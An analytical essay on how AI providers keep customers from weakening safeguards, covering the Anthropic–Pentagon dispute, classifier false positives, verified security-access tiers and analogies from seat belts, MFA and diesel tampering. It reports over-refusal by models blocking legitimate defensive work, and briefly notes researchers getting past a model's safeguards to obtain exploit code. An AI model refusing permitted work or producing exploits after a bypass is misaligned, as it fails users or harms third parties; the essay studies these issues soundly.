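The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an important customer of Anthropic. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

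Since March 2025, the Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for this work to allow offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

These bans were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Department used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. If the Department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a leak or the news.

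In autumn 2025, the Department nevertheless told Anthropic to drop every limit and accept a clause that let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully didn't give Americans enough protection. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

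The Department's main reason was that the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave more specific reasons. He said Anthropic had told the Department in December that the Department would have to call Anthropic in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in one operation. That operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to media reports in the court record. Amodei had told the Department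 that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Department for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He stressed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a serious objection to requiring a telephone call for an exception, because a commander may have only minutes to act. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's point about reliability, since a model that makes dangerous mistakes will make them in lawful operations too.

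Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the government. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On February 26, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

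The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Formal designations followed in early March.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in that agreement "safety theater", in effect a charge of symbolic compliance. His claim alone is weak evidence, because he was criticising a rival that had just won the business.

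### Two courts and two laws

The Department used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). One, a procurement law known as section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition. Congress assigned cases under that law to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

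On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the designation under section 3252 and ruled against the wider bans. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had hidden access to Claude. Nobody disputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Department was running it, or that the Department and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before use.

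Lin also noted that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. She also cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

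The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Department on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude through training, not a hidden switch. But the Department would need new versions, and Anthropic could build its own restrictions into them. The judges also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation.

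Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

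The two rulings can both stand because the legal definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. In practice, the Department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling was still in effect at that point (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

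Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

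### When the customer can punish the provider

Anthropic's refusal is evidence that providers don't always give way to valuable customers. The company put the $200 million agreement at risk and ended up losing much more. Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records Anthropic's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

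The case is weaker evidence about whether providers notice neglect, because the Department openly asked Anthropic to remove the rule instead of quietly doing the minimum. A Microsoft customer might similarly apply to turn off a filter. Anthropic could refuse the Department's request without knowing how it used Claude, but to catch a customer that leaves its alerts unread, Anthropic would need to know how that customer uses Claude.

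Later the same year, Anthropic did give way to banks and other businesses on data storage. It may treat its rules differently depending on what they protect. Anthropic said that giving up its limits on military use would erode its founding purpose. Cross-session monitoring, however, is one of several ways to detect misuse, and Anthropic could hope that a redesign would work as well.

The Department's behaviour is also hard to explain with the formula. Anthropic couldn't detect violations, so the chance of a penalty was low. A customer that cared only about the penalty could have signed the contract and ignored the bans. Perhaps officials expected their own lawyers and contractors to observe the terms. They may also have objected to the principle, or worried about how Anthropic would train later versions. If the first explanation is right, an unmonitored rule can still restrain a customer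 that intends to keep its contracts, and the fourth premise would be less important for large organisations than the formula implies.

Few other customers could have responded as the Department did. A dissatisfied bank can move its business elsewhere, but it can't forbid other companies to buy from Anthropic. The government tried to do that, and Lin found it had no legal authority to. The D.C. Circuit's narrower ruling still lets the Department exclude a supplier from defence work after the supplier refuses an essential term. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Department's demands and being legally treated as a national security threat. A provider that sells to the military now has to consider that risk before making a safeguard mandatory.

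Even so, the government kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, while both lawsuits were running, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model around that time, according to news reports that Lin cited. Anthropic had kept its two bans, but the government wanted its model. A provider whose model is easy to replace would find it harder to keep such bans.

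## When loosening a safeguard is justified

The Defense Department objected that a supplier was restricting lawful work. Many ordinary customers have a similar complaint about automatic safeguards, which can block work that almost nobody would consider harmful. Security teams have the best evidence for this complaint, because they handle the same malicious code and use the same vocabulary as the attackers they are trying to stop.

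In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading models from commercial providers. The requests contained real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

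Hugging Face said this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Bianco (2026) goes further in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group, Talos. He argues that safeguards meant for the general public are a fault when a security team uses the model, because every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, while attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse. He wants the organisation that uses a model to have the final say over what the model may do.

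The argument is strong because the customer often knows things the provider can't see. Hugging Face knew that it owned the systems and that its own staff were making the requests. Anthropic accepts that legitimate and harmful hacking differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier given only the request can't reliably determine either one.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) describes a more everyday case. An engineer asked Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to the wait, the identity check and the storage of his data, so he fixed the problem with an open-weight model. The block was a mistake by Anthropic's standard, because its list of what Fable 5's classifiers should allow includes fixing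 an already identified vulnerability.

### How often safeguards block legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes with 2,390 prompts from defenders in an American student competition, where teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Three models released in 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of the prompts, ranging from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate reached 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, but was zero for reading logs.

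Models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, against 11.6% of the others. Those students might have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers retried the same tasks without the mention. Refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused many of them. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, and training may have made models more likely to refuse anyone who claims to be one. That caution is reasonable, since anyone can type the claim, but an honest defender then needs some way to prove their role outside the conversation.

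These results concern old models and their trained-in refusals, so they don't measure how often today's classifiers make mistakes. The closest figure for a current product is Anthropic's statement that Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took this to be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests blocked, and said his firm's tests found that the classifiers blocked legitimate security prompts far more often. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic's figure counts correct and mistaken blocks together, across sessions that mostly have nothing to do with security. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the classifiers could block all of it and stay under 5%. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the share of legitimate security requests it blocks.

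Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Under what it calls a "safety margin", a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic then tightened the safeguards further, for reasons that had little to do with attackers. In June, Amazon researchers got around the safeguards and had Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's tests showed that much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code, so an attacker could get the same result from an older model. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99%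 of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging, which interrupted programmers more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

A provider can also reduce false positives without letting customers turn a safeguard off. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in testing, and that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). If so, most of the earlier blocks were false positives. Anthropic didn't say how much harmful content each version caught, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes reduced protection.

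### The car that wouldn't start

A safeguard that annoys honest people can also turn them against milder ones. This happened in the United States in 1974 with a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts.

Regulators had first tried a warning light and buzzer, which drivers silenced by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. From August 15, 1973, new cars had to have an interlock instead. It allowed each start only after everyone in front had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt.

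For the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, had observers record belt use in 19 cities. In the last two months of 1974, they found large differences between cars with and without the device:

| Model year | Lap and shoulder belt on | Lap belt only | No belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, with interlock | 41% | 10% | 49% |
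| 1973, with light and buzzer | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 1966–1971, with little or no warning | 5% | 11% | 84% |

The effect was already fading. In February 1974, 64% of people in the front seats of the new cars had worn both belts. In telephone interviews, a third of drivers said somebody had disabled the interlock in their car, usually by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13% sometimes got around it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back. Many had reason to dislike the system. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable, and 19% said the interlock had failed at some point, most often by preventing the car from starting after they had buckled up.

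After Congress received angry letters, the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. It ended in October 1974, about 14 months after it had begun. Congress also stopped regulators from requiring a continuous buzzer, so they required a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a rental-car test described in the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The backlash had therefore replaced a safeguard that many people evaded with one that had almost no effect.

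Even after a third of owners had disabled the interlock, people in cars fitted with it were about eight times as likely to wear both belts as people in cars one year older, so a safeguard that many people bypass can still be worth having. The problem was that the interlock was introduced too fast, not that it was compulsory. State laws later made wearing belts compulsory, with fines, and helped to raise use to 75% by the early 2000s. Before requiring the interlock, NHTSA seems to have paid for only one trial, in rental cars, and a third of the drivers in it said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Carmakers then had about six months to install it, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

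The interlock is a better comparison for the politics of AI safeguards than for the ethics. A driver who unplugs the interlock mostly risks his own life, so he has some claim to decide for himself, whereas a customer that switches off a classifier against cyberattacks risks other people's hospitals and bank accounts. AI customers also have more alternatives. Drivers couldn't buy a new car without the interlock, but an annoyed AI customer can move to an open-weight model the same week.

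### When many false alarms are worth it

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people planning harm. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones.

That may still be worth it. If each false alarm wastes $10 of somebody's time, the cost is $12 million a year. The classifier would justify that cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that did a trillion dollars of damage by about one in 80,000. Anthropic made this argument for blocking nearly all biology at first, saying that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

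The argument's weakness is that it can justify almost anything. Nobody can measure a change of one in 80,000, so a provider that names a large enough disaster never has to reduce its false alarms. The provider needs some evidence that the model gives an attacker something new. For biology, Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. For the code in Amazon's report, Anthropic's own tests showed that an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

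In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also cause the kind of harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. If a classifier delays a team that is trying to evict an intruder, the intruder has longer to steal data. The case for accepting many false alarms is therefore much stronger for weapons that could kill millions than for everyday security work, where a provider has to weigh the attacks a safeguard prevents against those it makes worse by delaying defenders.

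### Verified access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their safeguards for people who can show that they do security work. This addresses much of Bianco's complaint without relaxing the safeguards for everyone, which would help attackers as much as defenders.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
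| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised attacks on systems to test them; writing exploits | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Not published |
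| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Not published |

Anthropic requires applicants to disclose more for more dangerous work. For Defense Access, applicants prove their identity and describe their work. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must also name the team and its leader, document its security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. It must also show the team's skill through certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

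Even after approval, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference, and it keeps its biology safeguards on. Members may use their access only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

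OpenAI asks individuals for proof of identity, a paid plan and a physical security key. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by an outside company, followed by OpenAI's own review. If an individual is rejected, support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it, according to OpenAI. The company also removed some approved users by mistake, apologised, and told them to apply again without guaranteeing approval.

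The tiers differ greatly in what they unlock. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removed the separate checks around the model, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Most defenders don't need to make such requests, so the test doesn't show that Blue is useless. But on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI relaxes safeguards only for Red, and individuals can't apply for Red.

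Timing also limits verification, which mainly helps defenders who apply before an attack. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so even a two-day review would have been slow for a company that applied after discovering the attack. Defenders also have to test their access, because approved members of both programmes may still have requests blocked by mistake.

The programmes also give the providers a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms now compete partly on access to models. Anthropic says it weighs an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A capable defender doing honest work may never get access because of the country it is in.

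### Telling tailoring from hollowing out

A looser safeguard is easier to justify when the customer replaces the protection it removes and someone outside the company can check that the replacement works.

If a provider loosens a safeguard, its replacement has to protect the same people from the same harm. Suppose a provider relaxed its biology classifier so that hospital pharmacists could ask about toxins. The people at risk would be strangers whom someone might use the answers to poison, so a warning on the pharmacist's screen would not protect them. Named logins and a colleague who reads unusual questions would restore at least part of the protection. The provider could check whether this works by sending an alarming but harmless test question and seeing whether anyone at the hospital reacts.

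An outside party has to check whether loosening a safeguard is justified, because the settings alone look the same whether the customer has a good reason or none. The check also has to happen more than once, or the customer can let the replacement safeguard weaken, as a Stability AI customer could after its only inspection.

| Case | What replaces the lost protection | Who can check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
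| A firm loosens a violence filter for analysts of crime photographs | Nothing needed: the analysts already have the pictures | The provider, by asking who uses the system | Justified |
| A company loosens the filter on a public chatbot to reduce complaints | Nothing | Anyone who talks to the chatbot | Hollowing out |
| An insurer records jailbreak attempts without blocking them | Staff who read the records, if anyone does | Only the insurer | Unclear |
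| A verified security team uses Claude with stored traffic | Identity checks, limits on access and monitoring | Anthropic | Justified |

When a provider can't find out whether loosening a safeguard is justified, it has good reason to refuse if the possible harm is serious. The request may still be a sound one, since the insurer may read every record. For a marketing tool that writes email subject lines, the provider could reasonably take the customer's word.

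The hardest cases are customers that want both fewer blocks and no stored traffic. Either change may be legitimate alone, but together they remove two layers of protection. OpenAI generally requires customers with zero data retention (ZDR) to set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model. This replaces the protection lost when traffic isn't stored, and OpenAI can check it to some extent because it receives an outline of each alert. The requirement also indicates that Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI announced in August, is now in use for at least some customers.

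Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to have their traffic stored. But until EFS becomes generally available, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can combine ZDR with the relaxed safeguards for internal work. Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires, so it admits only Bedrock customers that have the exemption, whose traffic nobody stores. Oddly, this means that a Bedrock customer without the exemption can't join even if it is willing to have its traffic stored.

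Until EFS or something like it covers these exempt customers, Anthropic can check who they are much better than it can check how they use the model.

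## Designs that resist being weakened

A customer needs both an opportunity and a reason to weaken a safeguard. Some designs remove the opportunity, for example by running the safeguard on the provider's machines, while others remove the reason by ensuring that the safeguard causes customers little inconvenience. AI providers publish little about how well either approach works, so most of the evidence comes from factories, diesel trucks and business software, where users also disable protections.

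### The provider runs it on all traffic

If the provider runs a safeguard for everyone, customers don't have to switch it on. Microsoft's business software shows how much this can matter, because the company made one safeguard, multi-factor authentication (MFA), compulsory in stages. MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password.

Microsoft at first relied on each organisation to turn on multi-factor authentication (MFA) and was disappointed by the results, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Pushes MFA Adoption Via Conditional Policies* (2023). In 2019, it made MFA the default for new organisations, and in 2022 it began to extend the default to existing ones. Administrators could still turn MFA off, but most didn't. Weinert, who ran identity security at Microsoft, reported in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the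 World* (2022) that the 30 million organisations with these defaults suffered 80% less account compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. The default may not explain the whole difference, because these organisations may also have differed from other customers in size or in how often attackers targeted them.

Even so, after four years of a default that customers could remove, Microsoft put overall use of MFA at just over 37% in November 2023. From October 2024, it made MFA compulsory for anyone who manages its Azure cloud through its administration websites. Microsoft allows no opt-out, even for test systems or emergency accounts, and the requirement overrides any exceptions an organisation has made for particular users. It covered every Azure customer by March 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication phase 2 starting in October 2025* (2025), though customers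 with technical problems could postpone it until September. The 37% figure covers all kinds of users, while the mandate applies only to those who manage Azure, so the figure can't be compared directly with the mandate's coverage.

Fable's real-time classifiers are the closest AI equivalent, since they check even the traffic that Anthropic has temporarily exempted from storage.

For some rules, even a check that runs on everything can't avoid mistakes. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect check exists only when the rule is decidable. A perfect check blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one, and a rule is decidable if an algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it. A ban on 500 listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would delete someone's files isn't,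 because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do.

If no algorithm can decide a rule, no check can enforce it perfectly, because a perfect check would be such an algorithm. Any check must also make infinitely many mistakes, since a programmer could correct a finite number one by one and produce the impossible algorithm. A check that catches everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

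The theorem sets no minimum error rate, so a classifier could still be right nearly all the time in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend specifying, for any rule defined by meaning or effect, what error rate is tolerable, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. They also show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions if it checks every action of an AI agent before it happens and can stop it. A company that fears an agent will delete its database can therefore get a firmer guarantee by blocking the delete command than by judging the text that leads up to it.

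### It is fail-closed

A fail-closed safeguard stops the service when it is off or broken, so the customer can't drop the protection and keep using the product. For example, Bedrock refuses requests to Fable from an account that forbids storage.

Snowflake, a company that stores other businesses' data, moved to this design after a series of thefts in 2024 in which criminals signed in to its customers' databases with stolen passwords. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 customers that they might be affected. The affected accounts had no MFA, and some passwords that criminals had held since November 2020 still worked. Snowflake then announced that it would refuse all password-only sign-ins.

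Snowflake first promised to finish the change by November 2025, but moved the final stage to between August and October 2026 after customers complained about the complicated timetable. There seems to be no public confirmation that it finished on time. The company declined to say how many customers used MFA before the change, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so outsiders can't measure what the requirement achieved.

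Stopping the service gives people a strong reason to get rid of the safeguard, as the seat-belt interlock did. Factories have the same problem with movable machine guards, such as a door with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens it. Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had temporarily or permanently defeated a safeguard on 27.2% of machines, according to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation. The figure is rough because it is based on the impressions of people who chose to answer.

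Of the respondents, 45.4% said workers often or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when a hand breaks a beam. A light barrier also stops the work, but workers generally find it less of a hindrance than a door. So a fail-closed design can last if it seldom interrupts safe work.

An AI customer can't reach a classifier on Anthropic's servers the way a factory worker can reach the switch on the door. Frustrated customers respond in other ways, such as moving to another model or lobbying for an exemption. The banks that campaigned against 30-day storage didn't break the technical barrier, but Anthropic agreed to lift it for them.

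### It follows the model through every reseller

A rule that covers only one way into a system can be bypassed through the others. Microsoft's mandate initially covered administration websites but not the command-line tools that manage the same cloud. Microsoft began applying it to changes made with those tools in October 2025, but let customers with technical problems postpone that stage until July 2026.

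Snowflake first required more than a password in its own web interface. Under the timetable in Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, unless their employer required more, existing users could still reach the same data from reporting tools with only a password until the final stage, and so could anyone who stole that password. Trial accounts are exempt altogether.

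Customers can reach AI models in several ways too, because other companies resell them. Anthropic says of its conditions for covered models that "these policies follow the model". When it added Fable 5.2 to the list on November 9, 2026, the storage rule took effect in its own apps and on every reseller's cloud at once. Microsoft's adjustable filters, by contrast, are part of Microsoft's cloud, so they don't apply when a customer buys the same OpenAI model from OpenAI.

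The same rule can still work differently depending on where the model is sold, since resellers may do their own reviews and get classifier updates late. The rule also can't cover a different model, whether older or open-weight.

Refusals are the only safeguard built into the model. Ansari notes that a customer can erode them by retraining the model, while checks outside the model can survive retraining.

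### It is measured continuously

People who know when an inspection will happen can prepare for it, as European banks did when they cut their repo borrowing at the end of each quarter. A single visit to a factory might also miss most defeated safeguards. In the German survey, 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, but only 10% of all machines had one that was permanently out of action. On the other machines with defeated safeguards, workers disabled them for certain tasks and then restored them, so an inspector who arrived between those tasks would find nothing wrong.

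A certificate issued before the sale is even weaker evidence of how a product is used later. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) examined about 200 machines in German factories. According to a later DGUV paper, half of those with defeated safeguards carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety law. Stability AI's single inspection of a customer's moderation likewise shows little about what the customer does afterward.

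Where the provider stores all traffic, automated systems keep analysing it, so cross-session monitoring is continuous. A provider could also continuously measure how a customer responds to alerts. Suppose a company receives 200 alerts a week and must report its backlog every December 31. Its staff could ignore the alerts all year, clear them in the last week and report a backlog of zero, even though the average alert had waited about six months. A provider that recorded how long each alert waited would see the delays immediately.

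Continuous measurement has gaps too. Anthropic's temporary exemption left one that no later analysis can fill. Continuous measurement can also track the wrong thing. If the provider measures only how fast staff close alerts, staff can close each one within seconds without reading it.

### It checks results rather than settings

American diesel pickups show what can go wrong when a system monitors itself. They are built with filters and catalysts that clean the exhaust, and with onboard diagnostics that turn on a warning light if these fail. Some owners have a workshop remove the filters and catalysts and install software that stops the diagnostics from reporting a fault. The truck can then emit tens or hundreds of times as much of some pollutants. An inspector would catch this by measuring the exhaust, but not by reading the diagnostics alone.

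The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners had emissions controls removed from more than 550,000 diesel pickups between 2010 and 2019. That was about 15% of the diesel pickups in their weight class that the agency had certified with such controls. Staff analysed sales records from 26 companies and assumed that each device or program sold went into one truck. The agency warns that the estimate doesn't show how common tampering is nationally, because it covers only companies under investigation.

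The altered trucks, about one in seven of the fleet, will emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, as much as 9 million additional trucks with working controls would emit. This works out to more than twice what the whole fleet would emit with its controls intact. A safeguard can therefore lose most of its benefit even when the compliance rate is 85%. An AI provider that only counted how many customers kept a filter on could miss a similar loss if the few that loosened it sent most of the dangerous requests.

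An attack on an AI model may be so rare that a customer's reviewers never see one. Airport screeners may likewise work for years without seeing a bomb, so an uneventful shift doesn't show whether a screener was alert. Airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When a screener notices the picture and presses a button, the software shows that it was a test. It also shows a message if the screener misses it. Over time, managers learn what share of the test objects each screener finds, and they can compare this with how often the screener stops harmless bags.

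A provider could test a customer's response to misuse alerts in much the same way. With Anthropic's EFS, the customer's staff look up the conversation behind each alert, so a fake alert with no conversation would give itself away. The test therefore needs realistic traffic:

1. The provider agrees on the tests with one senior person at the customer, who doesn't tell the reviewers.
2. A test account sends a harmless imitation of a slow attack through the customer's system.
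3. The monitor raises an alert. If it misses the imitation, the provider records that failure and inserts the alert itself.
4. The customer's staff investigate the alert or leave it.
5. When they respond or a deadline passes, the provider reveals the test, so that nobody accuses an innocent colleague.

A few tests a year can expose a team that ignores most of its alerts, but they can't distinguish a good team from an excellent one. If a team treats every alert alike and properly investigates a share q of them, its chance of passing all of n tests is qⁿ. A team that properly investigates half of its alerts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten tests. A team that investigates 90% has a 35% chance, and the provider would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one lapse.

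Staff may learn to recognise the tests, especially if the provider reuses them. A team could pass by treating every alert as an attack, so the provider has to count false alarms too. The harder problem is that the provider can imitate only the kinds of attack it has thought of.

### A lapse costs the party that caused it

Owners who remove emission controls save on maintenance and may gain power or better fuel economy, while other people breathe the pollution. Civil penalties are meant to shift some of that burden back to those responsible. In 2020, the maximum penalty for each act of tampering was $4,819 for an individual and $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer. The EPA concentrated on the companies that made and sold devices for bypassing the controls, since it could stop thousands of removals by pursuing one seller.

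A later government can reduce the penalties again. In January 2026, the US Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop their criminal cases over emissions defeat devices, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The department relied on a new legal theory, disputed by the EPA's career lawyers, that tampering with the diagnostic software is only a civil offence. It said it would still pursue civil cases, according to E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. An AI provider can similarly stop enforcing a rule when enforcing it would mean losing an important customer.

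Making people bear the consequences themselves is not always enough either. A machine operator who defeats a guard risks losing a hand, yet many do it, presumably because it saves time every day and accidents are rare. About a quarter of the respondents to the German survey knew of an accident that a defeated safeguard had caused. Management also seems to matter. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards in companies where a superior had tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% where none had. DGUV takes this as evidence of managers' influence, though companies that tolerate the practice may also have worse machines. A lapse at an AI customer should therefore have consequences for whoever decides how many people read the alerts.

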